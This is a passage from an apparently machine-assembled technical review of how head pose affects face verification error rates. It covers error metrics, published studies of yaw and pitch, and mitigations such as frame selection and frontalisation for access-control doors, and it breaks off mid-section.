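# Head pose in face verification: measuring its effect and certifying systems for access control

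## Face verification, its errors and the angles of the head

Face verification automatically compares a new image of a face with the stored image of one claimed person to decide whether both show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, passport gates use it to check a traveller against the photograph in the passport's chip, and some buildings use it on doors and turnstiles. It works best when the person looks straight into the camera, and becomes less reliable as the head turns away, because the image then shows a different part of the face. Anyone who depends on a door controlled this way therefore has reason to ask at which head angles it still works, and what test or proof could support the answer.

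### From the claim to the decision

Suppose an employee, Maria, comes to an office door controlled by face verification. On her first day, the system photographed her and stored the picture, or numbers computed from it, as her *reference*. Today she holds her badge to a reader, which amounts to claiming that she is the person enrolled under its number. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard for testing biometric systems, uses access control as its example of such a claim. The steps that follow the claim are capture, feature extraction, quality checks, comparison with the one reference, and a decision. The standard covers fingerprints and voices as well as faces, so the details of each step depend on the technology.

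At Maria's door a camera captures the new image, the *probe*. A face detector finds the face in the frame, and it or a companion program marks a few *landmarks*, typically five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. In a step called *alignment*, the software shifts, turns and resizes the picture until the landmarks lie as close as possible to fixed template positions, then cuts out a small square. A neural network turns the square into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of one person and dissimilar for photographs of two people. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of face recognition, describes how the data shrinks from about two million pixel values in a surveillance frame to 12,544 in the aligned face, then to 512 numbers in the embedding and finally to one score. Any effect of Maria's head turn on the picture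 goes through the same reduction.

That one score, the *match score*, is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings x and y:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The computer multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists. Many systems scale every embedding to length one beforehand, so the sum is already the score. For example, the toy embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length one and score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings (about 16 degrees in this example), which is a different quantity from the angle of the head.

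The door opens if the score reaches a set *threshold*, which has no natural value. Three systems described in 2026 all use ArcFace, a common method for producing face embeddings, but their thresholds differ widely. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, uses 0.35. The robot in *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) uses 0.4, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, uses 0.72. All three search for a face among many stored ones instead of checking a claimed identity, but the threshold does the same job. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* bases its threshold on 200 pairs of images, too few to show whether a system accepts one stranger in a thousand. The owner of a door can learn very little from a threshold copied from another installation until someone has measured the errors with that door's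 own network, camera and users.

### Errors at the comparison and errors before it

The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, define both through two distributions of scores, one for impostor pairs (two different people) and one for genuine pairs (the same person twice). With a threshold t, their definitions amount to:

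FMR(t) = probability that an impostor score is t or higher

FNMR(t) = probability that a genuine score is below t

The same t appears in both lines, which is why nobody can lower one rate by moving the threshold without risking a rise in the other. Take ten genuine and ten impostor comparisons, with invented scores:

- Genuine: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33
- Impostor: 0.44, 0.36, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02

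| Threshold | Impostors accepted (FMR) | Genuine users rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

In the example, the threshold that gives an FNMR of zero also gives an FMR of 20%. ISO/IEC therefore require anyone who reports an FNMR to quote the FMR at the same threshold. The example also shows how a turned head can affect the FNMR. If turning lowers every genuine user's score by 0.10 and leaves impostors' scores unchanged, the FNMR rises from 10% to 30% with the threshold still at 0.40.

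A false match is a security failure because it lets in someone who has no right to enter, and probably nobody notices, since the door opens as usual. A false non-match is a usability failure that leaves Maria outside, where she tries again or calls the guard. Owners of access systems therefore tend to set the rate of false acceptances they can tolerate and accept the false rejections that come with it.

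Fallahi and colleagues imagine two systems with the same reported FMR of 0.1%. The actual rate stays near that figure in one system but fluctuates widely in the other, which they consider the greater security risk. An FMR averaged over all head angles could hide such a fluctuation. The rate also describes people who present their own faces in the ordinary way. ISO/IEC exclude deliberate attempts to defeat a system, with a mask for example, from their standard.

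Sometimes there is no comparison at all. A *failure to acquire* is an attempt from which the system obtains no usable image or features: the camera does not fire, the detector finds no face, or a quality check throws the picture out. ISO/IEC exclude these attempts from the FMR and the FNMR and count them in two broader measures, the false reject rate (FRR) and the false accept rate (FAR), which describe what happens to people at the door. With FTAR for the failure-to-acquire rate and one attempt per person, the formulas are:

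FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTAR)

How these errors are counted matters a good deal for head pose. Suppose one door compares every image and has an FNMR of 6%, while a second refuses turned faces, fails to acquire 5% of attempts and has an FNMR of 1% on the rest. The first door turns away 6% of rightful users and the second turns away almost as many, 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or 5.95%. But a data sheet that gave only the FNMR would make the second door look six times better.

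Most doors allow more than one attempt. ISO/IEC require testers to measure whole transactions directly, rather than multiply the error rates of single attempts, because one person's successive attempts are correlated. Pose is one cause, since someone too short for the camera looks up at it from the same angle every time. If the attempts were independent, three with a 6% error rate would all fail about twice in ten thousand transactions.

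### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe how a head is turned relative to the camera. *Yaw* is rotation to the side, as in shaking the head. *Pitch* is rotation up or down, as in nodding. *Roll* is rotation within the image plane, as when an ear tips towards a shoulder. Because these angles are relative to the camera, a high-mounted camera produces pitch even when the person holds their head level. ISO/IEC classify pose angle as a "presentation effect", a variation that comes from how a person presents to the sensor.

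Alignment removes roll and leaves most of the effect of yaw and pitch in the picture. The reason lies in the formula. *InsightTok* (2026), a paper on image generation that includes a face-alignment step, gives it as:

T(u) = sRu + t

Here u is a point in the image, s is a single scale factor, R is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and t is a shift (no longer the threshold). The software chooses s, R and t to bring the five landmarks as close as possible to the template. Roll is a rotation in the plane of the image, so R can undo it.

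Yaw is a rotation in three dimensions. If the camera is far away, a yaw of θ moves a point to the horizontal position x cos θ + z sin θ, where x is its original position across the face and z is its distance in front of the axis on which the head turns. Its height in the image does not change. Distances across the face therefore shrink, to 87% at 30 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees, while the distance from eyes to mouth stays the same. The tip of the nose also shifts sideways relative to the eyes because it has a larger z. Alignment with a single scale factor cannot widen the face again without lengthening it, and the alignment formula has no z term to correct the nose's position. The far cheek also begins to disappear from view, and rearranging pixels cannot recover skin that the camera did not see. Pitch causes the same problems in the vertical direction.

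A more flexible transformation could stretch a turned face back into shape, but it could also change the face's own proportions, such as the spacing of the eyes relative to the distance from eyes to mouth. To preserve these proportions, *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a study of face perception, allowed only shift, rotation and uniform scaling. These transformations don't remove the effect of yaw, which alters the same ratio, so someone with close-set eyes and someone who has turned a little to the side can look alike by this measure. The study rejected images in which the face did not point forward. An access control system can do the same, but it will have more failures to acquire.

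Alignment is still worth doing for turned heads. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* reports that it improves recognition significantly, especially for oblique poses and partly covered faces. This is consistent with the geometry, since alignment puts the eyes and mouth roughly in the standard positions for the network's input. Some distortion remains, and its effect on the network's accuracy has to be measured.

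### A door that searches

Maria's badge told the system which reference to use. Without the badge, the system would have to compare her probe with every reference it holds, the *gallery*. This is identification, or one-to-many search, and each additional reference is another chance of a false match. If the search consists of N separate comparisons, the chance that a stranger matches somebody, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is:

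FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR

The approximation holds when N × FMR is small. It comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a study of paperless aircraft boarding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the gates in the study, passengers show no boarding pass. A camera photographs each passenger, and the system searches a gallery of the people expected on the flight. The passenger claims only to be one of them. An access-control system can therefore run as a search, and its published error rates may then be search error rates rather than FMRs.

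To estimate these rates, Grother and colleagues simulated 567 flights. For each, they filled a gallery with airport arrival photographs of 420 people, then searched it with the same pool of roughly 130,000 photographs of travellers leaving the United States. They set thresholds so that one in 3,333 searches for people outside the gallery would return a match. By the formula above, this corresponds to an FMR of about one in 1.4 million. The most accurate algorithm failed to identify 0.13% of travellers when the gallery held one photograph of each, and 0.02% when it held about six. A leading algorithm from 2018 missed 1.29% with one photograph. In a gallery of 42,000, closer to the traffic at an airport security line, the most accurate algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.13% to 0.61%. Under the linear formula, keeping the same rate of false matches per search at that size requires an FMR a hundred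 times lower, though some products adjust their scores to the size of the gallery and do not follow the formula.

These percentages leave out people whom the camera never photographed. On visits to airports in June 2019, the NIST team found cameras that did not trigger, and others that triggered only after the passenger had moved away and come back. Sunglasses could keep the software from detecting a face, and a built-in quality check could discard the picture. Airline staff also sent some passengers, including very tall and very short ones, to the paper process before they had tried the camera. If a photograph is captured but the software cannot extract features from it, NIST's figures count this as a miss because the search returns no high score.

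Head pose matters at both stages. Many exit photographs showed mildly turned faces because the cameras shot quickly and did not wait for a frontal view, and those images went on to the matching stage. At the gates, Grother and colleagues saw children stand on tiptoe unprompted, sometimes successfully, to reach a camera mounted above five feet. They note that a child's height can affect head pitch and therefore accuracy. However, their simulation pools photographs from different cameras and airports, so its error rates are averages over whatever head angles those cameras captured. They also lacked the algorithms used at the gates, and they warn that their accuracy estimates may be too high because difficult cases were diverted to the paper process.

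The boarding study also suggests that security and usability are hard to separate. A passenger whom the system rejects goes to a staff member, who checks their face against a document and will probably let them board. An impostor can take the same route. If a door rejects many rightful users, guards have to check more people, and security then depends partly on how carefully a busy guard looks.

### Two meanings of "certify"

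Neural network researchers use "certify" to mean proving mathematically that a network's decision stays the same under every change to an input in a defined set. The set might be every yaw between −10 and +10 degrees of one given face, under a stated model of how yaw alters the image. Such a proof, called a *robustness certificate*, covers every case in the set, including untested ones, but none outside it. The certified decision can still be wrong, since a network may accept an impostor at every yaw in that range.

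To a buyer of door systems, a certificate is more likely to mean a document from an independent body stating that a product passed specified tests. This is *third-party certification*. It relies on counting errors in trials with a limited number of people, and ISO/IEC list checking products against stated performance requirements among the purposes of their standard. A test of the complete door could reveal a camera that never fires, though only for the people and head angles included in the test. A robustness certificate for Maria's network would not reveal this fault.

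## How much head pose changes error rates

Most face verification software works well when the head is turned 15 degrees to the side. At 45 degrees, published results vary widely. On photographs from the same collection, one program rejected no genuine users and another rejected more than half. In the two studies that compared directions, tilting the head up or down that far raised error rates more than turning it sideways, though the studies differ enormously on how much more.

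### Why turned faces are harder to match

A turned head raises error rates partly because it hides and foreshortens parts of the face, which alignment cannot undo. Alignment can also add errors at large angles, because it uses the eyes as landmarks and one of them is usually hidden beyond about 45 degrees of yaw. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022) aligned such faces by the visible eye and the corner of the mouth instead. For two of their four neural networks, they did not know where the developers had placed these points in profile pictures, so they found positions by trial and error. One of the two, Zoo-AttentionNet, rejected about 6% of genuine comparisons at 45 degrees and nearly all of them at larger angles. The researchers point out that only the networks with a known profile alignment avoided an abrupt loss of accuracy.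 Some of the errors attributed to pose in tests may therefore come from poor alignment.

Landmark detectors also make mistakes on tilted faces. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* that accuracy fell when two faces differed by more than 30 degrees in roll. This surprised them because alignment should remove roll, and they suspect that the detector misplaced the landmarks.

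The remaining cause is the training data. Networks learn to recognise faces from large collections of photographs, in which people mostly face the camera. In VGGFace, a collection of 2.6 million pictures of celebrities, only about 5% show a profile. Cao, Rong and colleagues (2018), in *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping*, argue that a network trained on such a collection becomes good at telling frontal faces apart but stays worse at telling profiles apart. They also mention that pictures with a large pitch angle are rare. Earlier work they cite found that people do only slightly worse when one of the two faces is in profile, while many algorithms lose more than ten percentage points. This supports the view that hidden skin is only part of the problem, since the visible half of a face evidently contains more identifying detail than those algorithms had learned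 to use.

### Thirteen cameras around one face

The cleanest recent measurement comes from *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025). The team photographed volunteers at the Biometric Evaluation Center (BEZ) on the campus of Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University in Germany, in a studio with fixed lighting and 13 cameras. One camera was directly in front of the face, and the others were offset by 15 or 45 degrees horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The team had enrolled 492 people, many of whom came back repeatedly, and used 2,476 recordings with a neutral expression and no glasses.

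The angle test compared the frontal picture in each recording with the angled pictures from the same recording, so hair, skin, expression and lighting were identical and only the viewpoint differed. A commercial program, called COTS1 in the study, scored each pair from 0 to 1, and the threshold for a match was 0.755. With frontal pictures only, this threshold rejected none of 41,600 genuine comparisons and accepted 24 of about 6.1 million impostor comparisons, a false match rate (FMR) of four in a million. All 24 false matches were between identical twins.

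| Camera position | Mean genuine score | Failure to acquire | All rejections (FRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° to either side | 0.995 | 0.04% and 0.20% | 0.04% and 0.20% |
| 45° to either side | 0.978 and 0.976 | 1.01% and 1.25% | 1.01% and 1.29% |
| 15° above | 0.995 | 0% | 0% |
| 15° below | 0.995 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 45° above | 0.939 | 6.38% | 7.31% |
| 45° below | 0.891 | 11.55% | 17.12% |

At 15 degrees, the viewpoint hardly matters in any direction. Across the whole collection, two frontal pictures of the same person, mostly taken on different days, scored 0.989 on average, so taking pictures on different days lowered the score more than moving the camera 15 degrees did. At 45 degrees, the camera below the face produced about 13 times as many rejections as a camera to the side. Frontal pictures of two twins scored 0.964 against each other, which is higher than the average person scored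 against themselves from 45 degrees above or below.

Most of the rejections happened before any comparison. The program obtained no template from 11.55% of the pictures taken from 45 degrees below. It compared the remaining 2,190 or so and scored 138 of them below the threshold, which gives an FNMR of 6.3%. For pictures taken from 45 degrees above, the FNMR was 1.0%, though the program rejected 7.3% of them in total.

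These figures are probably optimistic for access control at a door. Maria's reference may be years old, and her probe comes from a cheaper camera in worse light, so her score is already closer to the threshold before she turns her head. The results also depend on the threshold. Schulz and colleagues chose 0.755 because a real installation has to allow for poorer pictures than theirs. At 0.9245, where the two error rates for their frontal pictures are equal, even the average score from the low camera would count as a non-match. They ran the angle test with only one program. They also had no camera between 15 and 45 degrees, so the table doesn't show the angle at which errors begin to rise.

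The studio test also differs from a real head turn in its lighting. Moving the camera gives the same view of the face as turning the head, but the light stays fixed relative to the face. When Maria turns her head under a ceiling lamp or beside a window, the shadows on her face move. The studio test more closely matches a camera mounted too high or too low. The vertical angle is 45 degrees when the camera is as far above or below the person's eyes as the person is from it horizontally, which can easily happen at a narrow entrance.

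The angles in between matter to border authorities. A passport photograph has to be frontal, but holding travellers to the same rule at a checkpoint can take several attempts per person. Kurz, Carnap and Henniger (2026), in *Impact of Head Pose Angles on Face Image Quality and Recognition Performance*, therefore ask how far a probe may depart from frontal before recognition suffers. They validate thresholds for the head pose angles that Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), a program for judging face pictures, computes from an image. The operator of a gate can use such thresholds because the gate has only the picture from which to judge the pose. Any limit applies only to the program that computes the angle, since another program may compute 20 degrees from a picture for which OFIQ computes 25.

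### Yaw in steps of 15 degrees

Older studies covered yaw in finer steps. Many of them used Multi-PIE, which contains studio photographs of 337 people from 15 viewpoints, taken in up to four sessions. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues used its pictures from −90 to +90 degrees of yaw at intervals of 15 degrees. They enrolled each person with five frontal pictures, averaged the five embeddings and compared the average with the turned faces. They pooled the scores of 64 people at all angles, set the threshold to give an FMR of 0.1%, and then measured the errors on 65 other people. This imitates an installed system, which has to work on new people with a threshold set beforehand.

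All five systems in the test handled yaw of up to 15 degrees. At 30 degrees, the oldest system, a method from before the era of neural networks, had an FNMR above 40%, while the four neural networks still did well. At 45 degrees, FaceNet, from 2015, rejected about 35% of genuine comparisons, two later networks rejected about 6%, and one trained with the ArcFace method rejected none. In full profile, the ArcFace network rejected about 35% and another network, Idiap-Resnet50, rejected about 60%. The paper is not quite consistent about the ArcFace network, because its results section describes a slow rise in errors but its discussion implies an abrupt one. The test included only 65 people, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of a few percent.

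In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) tested five freely available programs on the same collection, making about 151,000 comparisons between a frontal reference and a turned face. The table gives each program's FNMR for the two directions of yaw. The last column gives its FMR in a separate test on Multi-PIE that did not vary head angle.

| Program | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° | FMR |
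|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 9.0 / 7.2% | 21 / 19% | 45 / 47% | 69 / 69% | 72 / 73% | 73 / 73% | 50% |
| VGG-Face | 4.5 / 3.2% | 6.2 / 5.0% | 17 / 22% | 44 / 41% | 49 / 37% | 35 / 45% | 83% |
| OpenFace | 5.0 / 4.2% | 11 / 9.9% | 36 / 42% | 57 / 50% | 50 / 63% | 72 / 73% | 77% |
| ArcFace | 9.9 / 7.4% | 19 / 19% | 53 / 58% | 85 / 85% | 90 / 90% | 91 / 91% | 48% |
| face-api.js | 0.8 / 1.2% | 2.8 / 5.8% | 1.6 / 2.8% | 7.3 / 9.5% | 32 / 42% | 80 / 79% | 19% |

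The error rates in the other columns need to be read alongside the last column. VGG-Face seems to tolerate a full profile better than the other programs, but it also accepted 83% of the impostor pairs as the same person, and a program that accepts nearly everyone will reject few genuine users at any angle. None of the five programs would be suitable for access control at these thresholds. The angle at which errors begin to rise steeply is more useful than the error rates themselves. That angle is between 30 and 45 degrees for four of the programs and beyond 60 degrees for face-api.js.

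Burgess and colleagues also tested changes in lighting and expression. Averaged over all rotations, the programs had FNMRs of 22% to 58%, compared with 2% to 20% for changes in lighting and 2% to 11% for changes in expression. However, the rotation average includes angles of 75 and 90 degrees, which people trying to get through a door will not present to the camera.

ArcFace appears in both studies, but the FNMR at 45 degrees is 0% in one and 53% to 58% in the other. The threshold cannot explain the gap, since the lower FNMR comes from the study with the much stricter threshold. The studies may have used different networks, because ArcFace is a training method and more than one network goes by that name. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues also marked the landmarks by hand, so no comparison could fail because the software had missed an eye, and they enrolled five pictures per person where Burgess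 and colleagues used single reference images. Nobody has separated these effects. The German test, which used a commercial program and pictures taken at the same instant, had a rejection rate of about 1% at this angle, including failures to acquire. A claim that face verification "works up to 45 degrees" therefore describes only one program in one test.

How researchers set the threshold can also make pose look less harmful than it is. When de Freitas Pereira and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a separate threshold for each head angle, the error rates fell drastically. They fell further when the researchers chose those thresholds on the test data. Both practices are common in published work. However, an ordinary door applies one threshold to every pose, and thresholds chosen on the test data give error rates that no new user will experience.

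### Pitch compared with yaw

Multi-PIE was of little help with pitch because its pictures vary mainly in yaw. Photographing many people at exact combinations of yaw and pitch is expensive, so Grimmer, Rathgeb and Busch (2023) generated synthetic images instead in *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data*. Their collection, Syn-YawPitch, contains 144 pictures of each of 1,000 invented people. EG3D, the neural network they used, builds a three-dimensional model of a face and renders it from a chosen viewpoint, so one invented person can appear at many angles with the same expression.

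The generator did not always produce the angle the researchers requested. When they asked for 90 degrees of yaw, the pictures showed about 45 degrees in one direction and 34 in the other. They found this by running a pose estimator on 100 pictures per setting, and they relabelled every setting with the median estimate. The relabelled collection covers yaw from −34 to 45 degrees and pitch from −21 to 34. They then compared each frontal picture with the same person's other pictures, using four open-source systems and a commercial one from Cognitec, at thresholds that gave an FMR of 1%.

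Performance remained stable within 20 degrees in both directions. All five systems were less affected by yaw than by pitch, and Grimmer and colleagues report FNMRs above 80% for positive pitch beyond 30 degrees. They also fitted a straight line to the scores, which gives a rough estimate of the drop per degree. For ArcFace, each degree of pitch lowered the match score by about 0.011, and each degree of yaw lowered it by between 0.006 and 0.009, depending on the side. A 30-degree rotation therefore lowers the score by about 0.34 for pitch and 0.19 to 0.26 for yaw. Across the five systems, a degree of pitch lowered the score between 1.2 and 2.3 times as much as a degree of yaw.

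Schulz and colleagues found the same order with real faces, but only at large angles. At 15 degrees, the vertical cameras did no worse than the horizontal ones. The evidence for this order comes from these two studies alone, because the other experiments described here varied only yaw, or yaw and roll.

The two studies differ widely on the size of the effect. The synthetic faces produced FNMRs above 80% at a pitch of 34 degrees. In the German studio, the FNMR at 45 degrees was 1.0% from above and 6.3% from below, even though the threshold let through far fewer impostors. Both teams compared views of one unchanged face, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference. The software may explain it, although the systems in the synthetic test included a commercial product. I expect the synthetic faces to account for a good part of it. EG3D was trained on photographs in which steep angles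 are scarce, and if it alters a face slightly while tilting it, a low comparison score is correct. Grimmer and colleagues reconstructed the three-dimensional shape of an example face from 320 generated views and found it consistent. This is good evidence that the generator preserves the overall shape, but weaker evidence that it preserves the finer details used to tell people apart.

It is not settled why pitch raises error rates more than yaw does. Grimmer and colleagues suggest that pitch leaves less of the face visible. They also consider that general-purpose systems may be biased towards variation in yaw. Cao and colleagues mention that steeply tilted faces are scarce in training data, which would produce such a bias. Symmetry may also contribute. When a person turns to the left, the right half of the face stays in view and looks much like the hidden half, but when the face is seen from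 below, no visible part resembles the hidden forehead.

### Difference in pose or distance from frontal

These results may arise because the two pictures show the head at different angles, or because at least one shows it far from frontal. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need pairs in which both faces are turned the same way. If only the difference in angle matters, two profiles should match as easily as two frontal faces.

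Lu and colleagues measured the effect of yaw on IJB-B, a collection of photographs and video frames taken under uncontrolled conditions, with about 3.9 million genuine and 16.4 million impostor pairs. They combined the scores of five networks and sorted the pairs by the difference in yaw. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, and much faster once it exceeded 30 degrees. They then sorted the pairs that differed by less than 15 degrees by how far, on average, the two heads were turned from frontal. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond 30 degrees. It was about as low for pairs in which both faces were turned by 45 degrees or more as for pairs that differed by 45 degrees or more. Lu and colleagues conclude that one extreme angle is enough to spoil a comparison, whatever the pose in the other picture.

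They recorded yaw without its direction because their system averages the features of each face with those of its mirror image. A face turned 40 degrees to the left and one turned 40 degrees to the right therefore have a difference of zero, though the two pictures show opposite cheeks. Some pairs in the "small difference" group may have been harder to match than the label suggests.

In *SqueezeFacePoseNet*, Alonso-Fernandez, Barrachina and colleagues (2020) go further and claim that the difference does not matter at all, only that the faces should be as frontal as possible. They tested a small network for mobile phones against two larger ones, using frontal, three-quarter and profile pictures of each of 368 celebrities. The table gives the networks' equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal) for comparisons between two single pictures.

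| Pair of views | SqueezeFacePoseNet | ResNet50 | SENet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal and frontal | 6.39% | 4.14% | 3.86% |
| Three-quarter and three-quarter | 5.47% | 3.13% | 2.87% |
| Profile and profile | 7.88% | 5.16% | 4.16% |
| Frontal and three-quarter | 6.09% | 3.68% | 3.36% |
| Three-quarter and profile | 7.02% | 4.25% | 3.71% |
| Frontal and profile | 8.15% | 4.99% | 4.48% |

Error rates seem to depend on both the difference in pose between two images and how far each is from frontal, with distance from frontal dominating at extreme angles, as Lu and colleagues found. The difference alone cannot explain the results, because two profiles have the same pose, yet all three networks made more errors on them than on two frontal faces. Distance from frontal alone does not fit the results well either. Pairs of three-quarter views had lower error rates than pairs of frontal views in every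 column, and replacing one of two profiles with a frontal image slightly increased errors for two of the three networks.

The effects of pose in the table are also much smaller than the effect of adding pictures. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues averaged five pictures on each side of the comparison, the equal error rate for frontal against profile views fell from 4.48% to 0.14% with SENet50. The table understates the effect of a turned head on a system with one fixed threshold, because each equal error rate uses a separate threshold for that pair of views.

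The dispute matters little in practice for most doors. Maria's reference is frontal, so the difference in pose between reference and probe equals the probe's distance from frontal, and both claims predict the same errors. They would predict different errors only if the door's owner enrolled her from several angles, which is one way to make a system less dependent on pose.

### Strangers who turn the same way

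Most of the errors described so far are rejections of the right person, but extreme poses can also cause false matches. Cao and colleagues trained a network that reached 99.3% accuracy on a standard benchmark, then tested it on frontal and profile pictures of celebrities. It tended to match profiles of different people with one another and to miss matches between frontal and profile pictures of the same person. Their examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

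This is probably because an embedding contains information about the pose as well as the person. Earlier work found that networks respond predictably to many changes in the input image. Building on this, Cao and colleagues moved the embedding of a profile towards that of a frontal face by adding a learned correction, which would be unlikely to work if pose did not affect embeddings systematically.

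A toy calculation shows what such a trace can do. Suppose that the embedding of a frontal face consists only of an identity part a, and that in profile it becomes

x = w a + k p

where p is a pose part that everybody in profile shares. Let a and p have length one and be perpendicular to each other, let w² + k² = 1, and let the identity parts of two strangers be perpendicular too. The match scores are then:

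- Two strangers, both in profile: k²
- One person, frontal and profile: w
- Two strangers, one frontal and one in profile: 0

With w = 0.8 and k = 0.6, the strangers in profile score 0.36 and the genuine pair scores 0.80. If the profile embedding carries less identity information, say w = 0.6 and k = 0.8, the strangers score 0.64 and the genuine pair scores 0.60, so no threshold can accept the genuine pair and reject the strangers. Real embeddings are messier, but this small model produces both kinds of error that Cao and colleagues describe, and from the same cause.

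Pictures of two strangers can probably have more in common than pose. Lu and colleagues found high-scoring impostor pairs in which both pictures were very blurred and had similar backgrounds. They therefore lowered the match score whenever the face detector gave either face a low confidence score.

The last line of the toy model is the reassuring one for access control, and some evidence supports it. In the Multi-PIE test by de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, all references were frontal, and the FMR stayed near the intended 0.1% at all probe angles up to full profile. Turning his head in front of Maria's door should therefore do little to improve an impostor's chance of being accepted, as long as her reference shows her from the front. If her reference had been taken from the side, an impostor in the same pose might have a better chance.

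In tests on Syn-YawPitch, Grimmer and colleagues lowered the threshold until it accepted 99% of genuine comparisons with faces at steep pitch angles. This produced false match rates above 80%, even though every impostor pair consisted of two frontal faces. The high rates therefore reflect the lower threshold, not the effect of pose on impostor comparisons. A door's owner who lowers the threshold to admit people who look up at the camera would also risk admitting more strangers, including those who look straight ahead.

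## Ways to make verification less dependent on pose

Instead of lowering the threshold, owners and developers can have the system wait for a frontal picture, redraw a turned face as a frontal one, correct the embedding inside the network, or store references from several angles. The best evidence for access control favours waiting for a frontal picture and storing several references. Redrawing the face has mostly made recognition worse.

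### At capture: waiting for a frontal view

A camera at a door records many frames per second, and the system needs only one good frame. In *frame selection*, software estimates the head pose in each frame and passes on only those close to frontal. Lai, Samoil and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Multi-Spectral Facial Biometrics in Access Control*, tried this with a Kinect, an inexpensive sensor that records a colour picture and the distance to each point. Their program fits a mask to the depth data, draws a line from the centre of the head to the nose, and measures the angle between that line and the camera's axis. It keeps the frame if the angle is at most 15 degrees.

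They tested it on Biwi and ICT-3DHP, two public collections of videos in which people turn their heads. The recognition rows show results for EigenFace, one of three older methods they used, and count only frames in which the software found a face.

| | Biwi | ICT-3DHP |
|---|---|---|
| Frames kept | 1,944 of 15,677 | 6,640 of 14,212 |
| Face detected, all frames | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Face detected, selected frames | 97.2% | 80.2% |
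| Person recognised, all frames | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| Person recognised, selected frames | 88.3% | 70.1% |

On the team's own videos, processing time fell from 415 to 280 milliseconds per frame, because estimating the pose took less time than searching every frame for a face.

The percentages rise because selection removes the difficult frames. On Biwi, it cut wrong recognitions from about 2,650 to 220, but it also cut correct ones from about 4,670 to 1,670. That trade-off works well for a door, provided that each person supplies at least one frontal frame. The Biwi results are probably better than the method would achieve elsewhere, since the pose estimator was trained on the same dataset. All three recognition methods also predate neural networks, which handle moderate angles much better, so a modern system could probably accept a wider range of poses and discard fewer frames.

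Lai and colleagues report verification results only with frame selection, so their experiment does not show that selection improves verification. Even with selection, a commercial program rejected 10.1% of genuine attempts on Biwi and 30.2% on ICT-3DHP, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. A frontal frame can still be dark, blurred or too far away.

Frame selection requires a pose estimator, in this case a depth sensor as well, and some waiting for a suitable frame. It can also refuse people whom the system might otherwise have matched correctly. Someone who walks past looking at their phone, for example, may never produce an acceptable frame, and the system then records a failure to acquire. An error in the pose estimate can also make the system discard a good frame or accept a bad one.

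A *prompt* is a request, on a screen or through a loudspeaker, to look at the camera, and is meant to prevent the refusal. It needs no change to the network, but it takes time and doesn't help someone who cannot hold their head straight or does not understand the instruction. There seem to be few published measurements of how much prompts reduce false non-matches, but behaviour at the camera does seem to matter. Lai and colleagues cite a 2010 benchmark in which the best algorithm rejected 0.3% of genuine comparisons at an FMR of 0.1%, while German passport gates of the same period turned away 5.5% of travellers for a failed face comparison at a similar setting. They attribute such gaps partly to airport logistics and untrained users. They prefer to film travellers while they use the passport reader, rather than send them to a special spot to be photographed.

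### On the image: redrawing the face from the front

*Frontalisation* converts a picture of a turned face into a synthetic frontal view before the network computes an embedding. One method fits a three-dimensional face model to the picture, rotates the model to face forward and renders it. Another uses a neural network trained on pairs of turned and frontal pictures to generate the frontal view directly. Both fill in the hidden parts of the face with plausible detail based on other faces or on the visible half.

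Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested one program of each kind, NextFace (three-dimensional) and CFR-GAN (generative). They also tested CodeFormer, which restores facial detail in poor pictures. Their data came from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 491,414 web pictures of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each source picture they built a lineup of six: another picture of the same person and the five pictures that the recognition network rated most similar to the source. The network succeeded if it ranked the right person first. The table shows how often it succeeded when they applied the programs to all the lineup pictures but not to the source picture.

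| Treatment | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |

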